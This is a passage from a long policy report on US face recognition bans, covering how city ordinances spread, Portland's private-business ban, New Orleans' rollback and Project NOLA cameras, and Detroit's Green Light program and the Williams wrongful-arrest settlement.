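In its testimony to the commission, the ACLU conceded that such technologies can help solve crimes and asked for safeguards. That was consistent with Crockford's two-level reasoning, but it meant the ACLU was arguing for rules at the State House and bans in the cities. The commission recommended further limits, and in January 2023 lawmakers introduced a bill to enact them.

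The bill appears not to have passed. In February 2026, *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), written for the Massachusetts branch, said there were "few, if any, guardrails" on the state's automated policing tools. By then the branch's main state bill was on consumer data privacy, which the Senate had passed and the House was considering. *State lawmakers look to put guardrails on Flock* (Castellani, 2026) reported that legislators had meanwhile turned to license plate readers, after 25 Massachusetts municipalities cancelled contracts with Flock in 18 months.

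Face surveillance bills were no easier to pass in other states. In the summer of 2019 the ACLU was advising lawmakers in New Jersey, California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New York, and Matt Cagle, the lawyer who had helped draft San Francisco's ordinance, said a new legislator called every few days. The Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, later counted 17 states where such bills failed in 2020 and 2021, including all five of those, according to SDM, a security trade magazine.

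### How the text travelled

City bans spread partly because copying one took little work. The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans* (2019) describes how Brian Hofer, chair of Oakland's privacy commission, pasted San Francisco's wording into Oakland's existing oversight law. After the first Oakland vote, council members from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ithaca, New York, called the council president to ask for the text.

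Cambridge passed a ban six months later. Elsewhere, having the text available was evidently not enough to get a ban passed. Ithaca appears on none of the published lists of bans, and neither do Davis, Palo Alto, Santa Clara County and the Bay Area's train system, all of which already had oversight laws that Hofer considered ready for the same amendment.

The ACLU of Northern California included a model ban in its 2020 toolkit, so the model came after the first laws and generalized from them. Its central sentence is San Francisco's. EFF compared the wording of 17 local bans, and its quotations show where two cities differ from the ACLU of Northern California text:

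| | Model ban | Berkeley | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Obtain, retain, access or use | Adds "request" to the list | Copied from San Francisco |
| Technology | Software that identifies, verifies or captures information about people from their faces | Not among EFF's quotations | Also covers heads and bodies, and software that infers emotion, associations or location |
| Results received by accident | Allowed if nobody asked for them; the department reports them to the council within seven days | Staff must generally destroy them promptly and log them in an annual report | Not among EFF's quotations |
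| Enforcement | Anyone may sue for a court order; courts exclude the evidence | Protects whistleblowers | Anyone may sue, and people the city searched can also win damages |

Both cities went further than the model in some respects. The model's most useful provision is probably the one that lets anyone sue, because people rarely learn that police have searched for their face. San Francisco still allows private lawsuits, but since December 2019 only people affected by a violation can bring them.

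Five of the 17 laws let police investigating a crime use the results of another organization's face search. EFF describes a case in which San Francisco police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photo of an unknown suspect, one of those agencies ran a face search without being asked, and the San Francisco police used the result. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reviewed 17 bans and found police departments that believed they could still use the technology in some form.

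### Minneapolis

The Minneapolis coalition, Safety Not Surveillance, was originally working for a broad surveillance oversight ordinance. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, the protests that followed made many residents afraid that police would use face recognition to identify marchers. The coalition put the broader ordinance aside and concentrated on a ban, whereas in the Bay Area the oversight laws had come first. Vice's *Facial recognition is racist. Why aren't more cities banning it?* quotes Munira Mohammed of the ACLU of Minnesota as saying that before that summer the case would have been harder to make to "your average, middle-aged, white resident of Minneapolis".

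The coalition's briefing lists ten arguments, with mass surveillance first and racial bias second. The coalition argues that face surveillance must stop "even if these disparate error rates were addressed". To the police argument that the technology can find wanted or missing people, it replies mainly that cities lack the expertise to write safeguards and that existing tools do the job better, though it offers no evidence for the claim about existing tools.

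The briefing's most persuasive page concerns Minnesota. In 2013 the state's legislative auditor estimated that more than half of the 11,000 police users of the driver's licence database had made questionable searches in a single year. Colleagues had looked up one officer's records, and that officer won more than $1 million in settlements. Even readers with no view on algorithms could see from this what officers might do with a face database. The briefing ends with links to 18 ordinances from other cities, including Alameda and Springfield.

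Campaigners could also show that local police were using the technology. Minneapolis police had no system of their own but had used the Hennepin County sheriff's 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. The city's ordinance therefore bars its police from using a partner agency's system or asking the partner to run a search. The council passed the ordinance, which has narrow exceptions, 13–0 on 12 February 2021.

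### How many bans, and when

Published counts of face surveillance bans differ. Combining the lists kept by EFF, Safety Not Surveillance and the ACLU of Massachusetts, and adding Anchorage, gives 22 cities and counties that have at some point passed a measure that supporters call a ban.

| Period | California and Massachusetts | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to May 2020 | San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Somerville, Brookline, Northampton, Cambridge, Springfield | None |
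| June to December 2020 | Santa Cruz, Boston, Easthampton | Jackson (Mississippi), Portland (Maine), Portland (Oregon), Pittsburgh, Madison, New Orleans |
| 2021 | Worcester | Minneapolis, King County (Washington) |
| 2022 | None | None |
| 2023 | None | Anchorage |

Nine places acted in the year before Floyd's murder and ten in the nine months after it, a modest rise in pace. The geography changed more. All nine of the earlier places were in California or Massachusetts, but seven of the later ten were elsewhere. The protests seem to have spread the idea to cities without long-running campaigns like those in the Bay Area. Boston's vote, a month after the murder, probably owed more to the campaign already under way there. On the day of the vote, the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020) also cited the recent case of Robert Williams, a Black man in Michigan whom police had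 wrongly arrested after a false face match.

The clusters are harder to interpret. Eight of the 22 places are in Massachusetts and five are in California. Officials may have learned from neighbouring cities, as Shipan and Volden's smoking data would suggest, but in each state a single ACLU branch was also taking the same proposal from council to council. Either process would produce much the same pattern.

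Then new bans nearly stopped. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023, though it missed Anchorage. Mohammed blamed the police lobby, which is strongest in state legislatures, and said that momentum fades without a tragedy or proof of harm to local people. In New Orleans, which cut back its 2020 ban within two years, organizers had to persuade one council member that cameras wouldn't end illegal rubbish dumping in her district. Rising violent crime also gave mayors and police a reason to ask for the technology. By then, campaigners had probably run short of cities where a ban was easy to pass, as the first three to act were all strongly Democratic, with left-leaning councils.

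Anchorage shows that a ban could still pass. Its sponsors drew on the laws of Oakland and both Portlands, according to the Anchorage Assembly's *Assembly Approves Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). Opponents offered a rewrite rather than trying to defeat the ordinance outright. Their version called face recognition "an effective tool for law enforcement", deleted the passage on misidentifying people of color and permanently exempted the police, according to The Northern Light's *Anchorage Assembly bans facial recognition technology*. The Assembly rejected the rewrite and voted 10–1 on 18 April 2023 to pass a version that the original sponsors supported.

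Anchorage still had the restriction in its city code in 2026, but by then the Assembly had approved an $11.8 million police contract for a center that can receive up to 750 camera feeds, along with plate readers and drones. The Assembly's *AO regarding surveillance technology* (2026) mentions both the restriction and the contract.

About 20 bans stand today, depending on what counts as one. The table has 21 places without New Orleans. That falls to 18 without Springfield, which passed a moratorium; Madison, which let its police keep using face recognition in human trafficking cases; and Pittsburgh, whose rule had loopholes that led one council member to call it "irrelevant". In May 2024 the Security Industry Association counted 21 cities and counties in 11 states, plus Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*.

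Such counts also leave out restrictions that no council passed. A mayor's executive order has kept face recognition out of city agencies in Syracuse, New York, since 2020, according to Central Current's *Syracuse lawmakers hear about dangers of biometric surveillance*. The city extended its limits to businesses in 2026, after that article appeared.

Milwaukee has a similarly informal pause. Holmes (2026), in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, reported that more than 60 residents attended a February 2026 meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission about face recognition. The next day the police department announced a voluntary moratorium on all use of the technology. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, noted that the commission and the city council were ready to act if the department did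 not. Residents won the moratorium without a vote, but the department can end it just as quickly as it began.

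## Portland, Oregon, 2020: extending the ban to private business

San Francisco and the cities that copied it had restricted only their own agencies' use of face recognition. On 9 September 2020, Portland, Oregon, became the first American city to ban private businesses from using it too. The council's four sitting members unanimously passed two ordinances that afternoon, one for city bureaus and one for businesses.

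### What the two ordinances forbid

The first ordinance, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus*, took effect immediately. Bureaus may not buy the technology, test it or accept it as a gift. They may not ask an outside body to run searches for them or knowingly let anyone else use the technology on city property. Staff may still unlock their phones with their faces, use social media that detects faces, and run software that finds faces in a recording so the city can blur them before release.

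Anyone injured by a violation can ask a court to order the city to comply, but cannot win money and must first give the city 30 days to correct the problem. San Francisco had added a similar waiting period nine months earlier.

The second ordinance, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*, took effect on 1 January 2021. It applies in "places of public accommodation", a term from anti-discrimination law that covers shops, banks, hotels, restaurants and most other businesses open to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition* (2021) advised firms in the city to review their use of the technology and consider stopping.

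The ordinance has three exceptions. A business may use face recognition to the extent needed to comply with federal, state or local law. People may use it to unlock their own phones and computers, including ones their employers issued. Social media services may detect faces automatically. The ordinance also doesn't cover private homes and clubs, or government agencies other than the city, such as the county sheriff and the regional transit agency.

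Anyone injured by a "material violation" can sue the business for damages or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater. The court may also order the business to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, but only if the plaintiff sent a written demand at least 30 days before suing and the business did not then offer at least as much as the court awards.

The prohibitions in both ordinances last only until the city adopts rules to replace them, so they are strictly speaking moratoriums, though supporters and opponents alike called them bans. Neither ordinance sets a deadline for writing those rules, so in practice the prohibitions work as bans unless a later council acts.

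### Ten months of drafting

Jo Ann Hardesty, a member of Portland's city council, proposed the private ban in 2019 after San Francisco's vote. She originally wanted it to cover employers who identify their staff by face, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. She argued against delay in an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Portland and Denver consider bans on municipal agency use of facial recognition*: "The longer we wait, the more this technology will become spread through our community."

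Hardesty also had help from city staff whose job already included this work. In June 2019 the council had adopted privacy principles and told the city's planning bureau and equity office to turn them into policy. Smart City PDX, the planning bureau's program on data and technology, drafted the ordinances with her office and the mayor's. In San Francisco, by contrast, an ACLU lawyer had helped write the bill.

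The drafters worked in public, releasing a first draft of the city-use ordinance on 8 November 2019 and then holding two council work sessions and a workshop on the wording. At the 28 January 2020 session, the ACLU of Oregon, the Urban League and the environmental group Verde spoke for a ban, and two business associations opposed banning private use. Mayor Ted Wheeler suggested that the equity groups and the technology industry look for common ground. Hardesty answered, "I think we have to do the ban first," according to GeekWire. Two other commissioners agreed with her.

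The council had expected to vote in April but did not do so until September. By then Portland had seen more than 100 days of protests over police violence, and the emergency clause in the city-use ordinance cites the immediate concerns of Black, Indigenous and other residents of color. A majority of the council had already backed a ban in January, four months before George Floyd's murder, so the protests can't have created that majority, though they surely made it harder to vote no.

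Outside groups added public support late in the process. Fight for the Future, a national digital rights group with an organizer living in Portland, collected more than 1,200 signatures, and Oregonians emailed the city at least 350 comments in the last 24 hours, according to the group's *Portland Enacts Strongest Facial Recognition Bans in US* (2020). A coalition letter published by EFF (2020) was signed by local groups such as PDX Privacy and Portland Tenants United and by experienced Bay Area groups including Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice. Its petition concerned government use, the part of the package that other cities had already tried.

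### What each side asked for in July

The city published full drafts on 1 July 2020 and attached the replies to the final ordinance. The City of Portland's *Title 34 Digital Justice* lists 19 submissions, and readers can compare the requests in the letters with what the council passed.

| Who asked | Request | What the council passed |
|---|---|---|
| Port of Portland, which runs the airport | Exempt airlines' processing of passengers | No exemption, but businesses may do what federal law requires |
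| Oregon Bankers Association | Exempt banks | No exemption |
| Bankers and the Portland Business Alliance | Remove individuals' right to sue businesses | Right kept, with a $1,000 daily minimum, but only for people "injured by a material violation" |
| Portland Business Alliance | Make the private ban temporary, like the one on bureaus | Private ban lasts until the city adopts a model for regulation |
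| Secure Justice | Shorten the time the city has to correct a violation from 90 days to 30 | 30 days |
| Secure Justice | Let people who sue win fixed sums and legal fees | Granted against businesses, refused against the city |

The Port defended the airline exemption in a letter, arguing that checking a traveller's face against a passport photo confirms an identity the traveller has already given, and that most travellers can opt out. Within a week, residents were writing to object. Ten of the 19 submissions were emails against the exemption, most of them in the same words. Form letters are weak evidence of how many people care, but these had the narrow purpose of opposing one clause before the drafters settled the text.

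Business groups may have gained more from how the ban defines face recognition than from any exemption. The Portland Business Alliance, the local chamber of commerce, complained that the draft covered software that detects faces without identifying them. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, now in the city code, covers only processes "using Face Recognition", which it defines as one-to-many search. Read literally, that definition excludes comparing a customer with a single stored photo, which is how the Port said its boarding gates worked. No court seems to have ruled on whether that reading is correct.

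### Amazon and the trade associations

Amazon, which sold Rekognition, had never lobbied Portland's government before. The City of Portland's *Lobbying Registration Report for Q4 2019* lists one Amazon employee and four people from the Portland firm Oxley and Associates as lobbyists for the company. The register does not record topics or spending, but other disclosures kept by the City Auditor do. Amazon spent $12,000 on lobbying the city in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon launches low key campaign to derail Portland face scanning law*, and GeekWire put the total at $24,000 by the time of the vote.

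Amazon gave no public testimony and declined to comment, so the clearest account of its aims comes from Hardesty. After Amazon's lobbyists met her staff, she told GeekWire that the company hoped to stop the ban or at least "soften the language". Salon (2020) reported that Amazon was worried the ban would set a precedent for other cities.

Trade associations made the public case against the ban. The most complete argument came from the Portland Business Alliance and the Technology Association of Oregon, which jointly urged the city to prohibit harmful uses rather than the technology itself. They would have accepted a moratorium on using face recognition to track people, along with accuracy standards and human review of matches. They wanted to protect uses that customers choose, such as hotel check-in. They also pointed out that the exception for social media favored online platforms over local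 shops, and that a state or federal privacy law might soon override the ordinance.

The bankers cited a federal rule that requires banks to have a security program. The passage they quoted mentions cameras and alarms but not face recognition, so it probably would not have let a bank use the ban's exception for complying with the law. They also weakened their claim of urgency by describing in their letter how staff compared photos by eye at cash machines, and by saying that few Portland banks yet used devices that did this electronically.

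The Security Industry Association warned that lawsuits could be catastrophic for small firms already struggling in the pandemic, and pointed to Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent. After the vote, it called the ordinances shortsighted (Security Industry Association, 2020). Another vendors' group, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, attacked the city's evidence. The ordinance described the technology as having unacceptable gender and racial bias, although NIST had found "undetectable" differences for the best algorithms.

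That criticism was fair, since the drafters had relied on the accuracy argument more than the San Francisco coalition had. But they had a second reason for the ban that didn't depend on error rates. Portland couldn't tell good products from bad ones, had no certification scheme to rely on, and couldn't check how a shop stored its customers' face data.

Larry Kirsch, a retired economist, used that reason to argue against the ban. Kirsch (2020), in *Comments in OPPOSITION to Portland's Proposed Ordinances on FACIAL RECOGNITION TECHNOLOGY*, told the council that if it lacked the capacity to evaluate products, it should build that capacity. He proposed a temporary moratorium, during which residents, companies and outside experts would write standards and test products against them. He thought companies would work hardest on standards if failure meant losing the market. Hardesty's approach of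 banning first also gives companies a reason to negotiate, since they can't sell until they satisfy the city. Under Kirsch's plan, the restriction could have lapsed if they delayed.

The opposition was weakened because almost no local business had anything to lose. The City of Portland's *Impact Statement* says that the technology was not widely used in places open to the public, and the Alliance agreed. The known exception was Jacksons, a convenience store chain that used face recognition at three Portland stores to decide whom to let in, and credited it with deterring theft. No individual business opposed the ban in public. Acting early, as Hardesty urged, was therefore also good politics, because a council that waited would have faced shopkeepers defending equipment they had already paid for.

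### Company pauses and Washington's law

While the drafters were revising the ordinances, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition. In June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Microsoft then announced that it would not sell the technology to state and local police until there was a national law, and Amazon announced that it would stop such sales for one year. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020) notes that such companies had until very recently lobbied hard against bans.

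While it was lobbying Portland's council, Amazon said that it had long wanted governments to adopt "stronger regulations" and that Congress appeared ready to act. The lobbying and the statement are compatible if Amazon preferred rules to prohibitions, and federal rules to a city's, but the lobbying made its talk of reform harder to believe.

The pauses applied in places that a city could not regulate. The sheriff of Washington County, next to Portland, had used Rekognition since 2016, according to GeekWire, and stopped when Amazon announced its pause. But the companies could end the pauses without anyone's approval, and police could buy from other vendors. New America pointed to Clearview AI, which builds its database from photos on social media, and to reports that police were still identifying protesters. The pauses also did not restrict shops. Jacksons had bought its system from Blue Line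 Technology, according to Biometric Update's *Portland, Oregon bans face biometrics for businesses and local police*.

Congress did not pass such a law during Amazon's one-year pause, and in May 2021 the company extended the pause indefinitely. IBM's withdrawal proved narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 the company signed a contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that includes face matching.

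Washington State offered a third model. In March 2020 its legislature passed SB 6280. Microsoft supported the bill, and its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. The law, in force since July 2021, lets state and local agencies use facial recognition if they first publish a report on how they will use it and hold public meetings. Trained staff must review decisions with serious consequences, vendors must allow independent testing, and police generally need a warrant to track someone. An October 2019 filing with the Washington Public Disclosure Commission lists facial recognition among the topics Amazon lobbied on.

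Microsoft argued that a state could set workable safeguards immediately without giving up searches for missing people. The ACLU of Washington wanted a moratorium and saw the law as a weaker substitute that would make police use of the technology look settled. Both had a point. The law governs sheriffs and state agencies in places where no council would have passed a ban, but it lets the agencies decide whether to use the technology and does not regulate private businesses like Jacksons. It did not prevent stronger local action, since King County, which includes Seattle, passed its ban in 2021.

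### Enforcement since 2021

Nobody in Portland's government is responsible for enforcing the private ban, so compliance depends on lawsuits. *Portland's New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, predicted a possible wave of costly class actions. No such wave appears to have come. Businesses may have obeyed, since the threat of $1,000 a day gives a cautious company good reason to. It is equally possible that customers can't tell when a camera is using facial recognition on them. The rule on legal fees also encourages quiet settlements, because a business that settles after the first letter avoids paying the other side's legal fees and leaves no court record.

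In July 2020, Brian Hofer of Secure Justice warned the city that an injured person "will almost never discover" a search that happens at a distance and in secret. He proposed letting anyone sue, injured or not, as Oakland does. The council did not adopt that part of his proposal.

Campaigners in Portland, Maine, used a ballot measure to strengthen the ban on city use of the technology that their council had passed in summer 2020. Voters approved the measure that November, and Security Magazine headlined it as a new ban. It let people whom the city had unlawfully surveilled sue for money, and it made violations grounds for disciplining staff. The vote also protected the ban, because the city bars its council from changing a voter-approved ordinance for five years.

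The Portland, Oregon, ban for private businesses was still in the city code in early 2026, with its dollar amounts and exceptions unchanged. The council has evidently not replaced it with the intended regulatory model. Few cities besides Syracuse have followed Portland in restricting businesses.

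## New Orleans and Detroit: a ban cut back and a ban never won

Most of the campaigns described so far won, so they cannot show whether a broad coalition and proof of harm are enough. New Orleans and Detroit are a better test. Both are majority-Black cities where many residents worry about violent crime. In 2020, coalitions in both cities asked their city councils to stop police from using face recognition. New Orleans passed a ban, one of about 20 in the country, and cut it back 19 months later. Detroit's council renewed the police department's face recognition contract three months after the public learned that officers had relied on a false match to arrest an innocent man.

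### The New Orleans ban

Eye on Surveillance, a coalition of local groups, began outlining a ban in spring 2020. Vice's *Meet the Musicians and Strippers Who Beat Facial Recognition in New Orleans* describes how the coalition drew on bans in other American cities, on the campaign group Stop LAPD Spying and on the European Union's data protection law. Council member Jason Williams wrote the bill with the coalition and introduced it that summer.

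The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance tech* reported that the first draft would have banned plate readers and required approval, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. By December the sponsors had dropped all of these provisions. New Orleans kept its ban but lost most of the oversight, unlike San Francisco, which had put a one-sentence ban inside a long oversight law.

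Revelations about the police then strengthened the campaigners' case. City officials had denied for years that police used face recognition, but in November The Lens revealed that detectives had access to it through the FBI and the state police. The ACLU of Louisiana (2020) obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, going back to 2018, in which detectives asked the state police to search for faces. Shaun Ferguson, the police superintendent, told the council that he had not known about this access and that his department had no policy on it.

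Ferguson also defended the tool, saying it was no different from Crimestoppers, through which police already publish photos of suspects and members of the public sometimes name the wrong person. Some council members wanted to defer the vote while the department wrote a policy. According to WWNO (2020), Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance told them the aim was to "defer it to death". Williams and another council member, Helena Moreno, argued that the city should ban the technology until it had proper rules.

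The council passed the ordinance 6–1 on 17 December. It banned face recognition, predictive policing, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, and devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls. City officials could still use evidence from a face search if nobody in city government had requested or known about the search.

### Crime rises and the council changes its mind

In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches again. Violent crime had surged, and New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates of any large American city that year. POLICE Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported that Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups supported the change.

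In May, a coalition led by Fight for the Future and including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) warned the council in a letter that the banned tools had no demonstrated effect on crime. The letter, *NOLA Coalition Letter Supporting FRT Ban* (EPIC, 2022), also cited malware attacks on the city as a reason not to collect facial data at all. The ACLU of Louisiana, in *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance Ban*, said that police and the ordinance's sponsors had both admitted having no evidence that face recognition would reduce violence. The council passed the ordinance anyway, perhaps because members wanted to be seen to act. The council had also changed, since Williams had left to become district attorney within weeks of the ban and five of the seven members had taken office in January 2022.

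Governing reported that under the new rules, a state intelligence center ran the searches, and police could use a match as a lead but not as grounds for an arrest. The 47 eligible crimes ranged from murder to purse snatching. The council had considered requiring a judge's approval, but judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough.

In the first months under the 2022 rules, police got approval for ten requests, and four returned possible matches. Officers later obtained an arrest or warrant in two of those four cases, though the department acknowledged that separate investigative work may have produced the identification. They also caught one false match before acting on it. Politico reviewed about a year of requests and found, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association, that most searches failed, few led to arrests, and police used the tool disproportionately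 on Black people. The rules seem neither to have done much against violent crime nor, on their own, to have produced mass surveillance.

### Project NOLA

Meanwhile, police were getting live face matches from a private source. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Homes and businesses pay to connect cameras on their property to his network, which now has more than 5,000. He added live face recognition in 2022. By December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), about 200 cameras were comparing passers-by with "hot lists" of around 250 people. Some were wanted by police agencies, and Lagarde had chosen others because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

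Officers could use the system without a city contract by downloading an app and signing up for alerts, as Lagarde explained in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025). The 2022 ordinance allowed limited searches in investigations but forbade using face recognition as a "surveillance tool". In April 2025 the new superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts because they might be illegal. The next month, The Washington Post exposed the arrangement and found that the system had played a role in dozens of arrests and that police had not told the people they arrested about it.

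Supporters had a stronger case for the live system than for the searches of 2022. When ten men escaped from the city jail in May 2025, the state police sent Lagarde their details. His cameras found two of them in the French Quarter in less than ten minutes, and police caught one as a result. Kirkpatrick told the council that everybody had seen the benefit of an immediate alert, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Tim Blake, whose French Quarter bar has a Project NOLA camera above the door, told NPR that he and his staff felt safer. Lagarde argued that his network was more accountable than a city system because anyone hosting a camera could unplug it.

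But unplugging gives control only to the building's owner, not to people walking past. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* reports that about 70% of residents supported police use of face recognition in investigations. Like San Francisco's poll on tracking, that figure does not measure support for what the council was considering, which was whether to scan everyone in the street.

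### Stopping the live system, on paper

In May 2025 council members introduced an ordinance to authorize live face recognition with reporting rules. Eye on Surveillance responded by recruiting groups that did not usually work on surveillance. Edith Romero, one of its organizers, says in Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance* that these included teachers, immigrants' groups and Voice of the Experienced, a group led by formerly incarcerated people. The coalition held teach-ins, met council members and took residents out to map the cameras. On 19 August the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, urged the city to drop the ordinance, arguing that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant. Two days later Oliver Thomas, one of the ordinance's proponents, withdrew it, according to Action Network's campaign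 letter *Stop Ordinance 35,137*.

Romero credits the coalition, which probably deserves some of the credit. But killings had fallen steeply since 2022, Thomas was running for mayor, and council members wanted clearer answers about how police had already used the alerts. Immigration enforcement had also given opponents a new argument. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could stop the state or federal government from taking over a system New Orleans had built.

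Her argument made a city-run network less attractive, but the private network remained. Kirkpatrick, who wanted the city to have its own system, had pointed out that a government can't control privacy through a private business. Whittington concluded that without a clearer prohibition, New Orleans had "defaulted to a private model".

The pause was incomplete. Lagarde told NPR in December 2025 that he still sent police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted wanted people. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that officers had regained remote access to the cameras in November, without the live face alerts. But emails from that month, which researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests, show that officers were also sending Lagarde photos so that he could find suspects. The department dismissed Wollenweber's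 complaint, saying that sending the photos did not count as "use" of face recognition. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) infers that the practice continued into 2026, which is plausible, though the newest emails he had were from November.

The 2022 ordinance still appears to be in force. In March 2026 police announced plans to send drones to emergencies ahead of officers, and in August the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on drone flights, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Moreno, who had spoken for the ban in 2020, was by then mayor, and the city was short of money. She took what her administration called a "serious look" at a $300 million federal program that pays for police technology in cities that cooperate with deportations, among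 other conditions. After weeks of local opposition, described in Ludwig's *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026), the city decided on 31 August not to apply. Six years after its first campaign, the coalition could still influence city hall, but it had not ended police use of the cameras.

### Detroit's Green Light cameras

Detroit also built its camera network with private money, but there the police ran it. Under Project Green Light, which began in 2016, gas stations, shops and restaurants pay for cameras that send live video to police headquarters, and a flashing green light outside signals to customers that police are watching. In 2017 the police signed a contract with DataWorks Plus to add face recognition. They did so without public input, according to Pandey and Saxena (2026) in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of public participation in three government technology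 programs.

Civil rights and community technology groups fought the software through several rounds of hearings. They had some early effect, and in 2019 the civilian board that oversees the police limited face searches to serious crimes and prohibited live scanning. Stanley writes that Detroit had invested in live face recognition but never turned it on, because officials realized how much opposition it would cause.

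The campaign's best chance to end the program came on 29 September 2020, when the contract was up for extension. Tawana Petty, an organizer with the Detroit Community Technology Project, told the council that the city was using a biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. This was broadly right, although Jackson, Mississippi, which is mostly Black, had passed a ban the month before. Besides objecting to the technology's error rate, she was asking why Black Detroiters should accept surveillance that people elsewhere had refused.

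The council extended the contract. Council member James Tate, who voted for it, said victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available" to bring about justice. That is a serious argument in a city with Detroit's level of violence, since victims, too, are mostly Black residents and many business owners had paid to join Green Light. James Craig, the police chief, had argued that analysts checked the software's suggestions before detectives used them. He had also conceded that the software would name the wrong person about 96% of the time if police relied on it alone. Craig saw that error rate as a reason for human review, though opponents could cite it as a reason to stop using the software.

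In 2021 the coalition won a surveillance oversight ordinance called Community Input Over Government Surveillance. It applies to new technology, so it came too late to block the face recognition system. It also has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and Petty objected that the police would decide what counted as exigent and that the council would approve extensions in closed session.

### The Williams settlement

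The council had voted to extend the contract after the public learned that face recognition had led to a local man's wrongful arrest. In 2018 a man stole watches from a Detroit shop. The state police used software to compare a poor-quality still from the shop's video with a photo database, and it suggested Robert Williams, based on his driver's licence picture. Detroit police put the picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The case became public that June.

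Williams sued with the help of the ACLU, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and a set of binding rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone on the strength of a face match alone, or of a match followed directly by a photo lineup.
- Police may not put someone in a lineup because of a match unless independent evidence links that person to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
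- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule addresses the weakness in the eyewitness check that William Brooks, the Massachusetts police chief, had suggested. It might also have helped Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police wrongly arrested her in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face match and a lineup, despite the department's 2019 policy.

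The settlement left the software in place. Cancelling the city's contract wouldn't have prevented Williams's arrest, because the state police ran the search. To prevent it, a ban would have needed the same clause as Minneapolis's, which forbids asking partner agencies to search.

### What happened to the opposition in Detroit

Pandey and Saxena, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argue that Detroit's hearings absorbed the opposition without changing the outcome, through a mechanism they call the legibility trap. When an agency must show that it consulted the public, it records what it can process, such as attendance and comments sorted by theme. A request for better data security fits those records more easily than a demand not to use the system at all, which officials turn into one preference among many that they can outweigh. In their reading, this happened when the council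 heard Petty's point about race and Tate answered by citing the wishes of crime victims.

The two researchers analysed 22 documents: eight on a child welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on Detroit and seven on Oakland's surveillance oversight. For each one, they recorded whose voices were included, how officials described residents' views and justified the decision, where in the text residents' views appeared, and what residents had said elsewhere that the official text left out. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

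The method can help show how officials write up dissent, but it can't establish why the council voted as it did. The evidence for the September 2020 hearing is a report by radio station WDET that quoted only some of what people said. A simpler explanation is that most council members understood the demand to drop the technology and disagreed with it. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that deciding what is missing from a document takes judgement, and they report no statistic for how often the two coders agreed. They also understate what the Detroit campaign won, since police never turned on the live system. Their cases are all American and all had organized opposition.

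Their remedy is to give residents authority outside the police department before any hearing takes place, including a legal power to refuse a technology and an independent body to review it. Oakland came closest, but its privacy commission relied on nine volunteers without full-time staff, and the dispute over documents that police had withheld led to a lawsuit. A legal refusal also may not last. New Orleans police had to obey the city's 2020 ban, but the votes of four council members were enough to weaken it.

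### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia legislators changed course even faster. Delegate Lashrecse Aird proposed limits after news reports that police in Norfolk had used face recognition without the knowledge of the mayor and most of the council. Senator Ryan McDougle's amendments turned her bill into the near-ban of 2021, which covered local and campus police. Its strictness surprised some local departments, according to Governing, and a loophole let the state police keep running searches for them.

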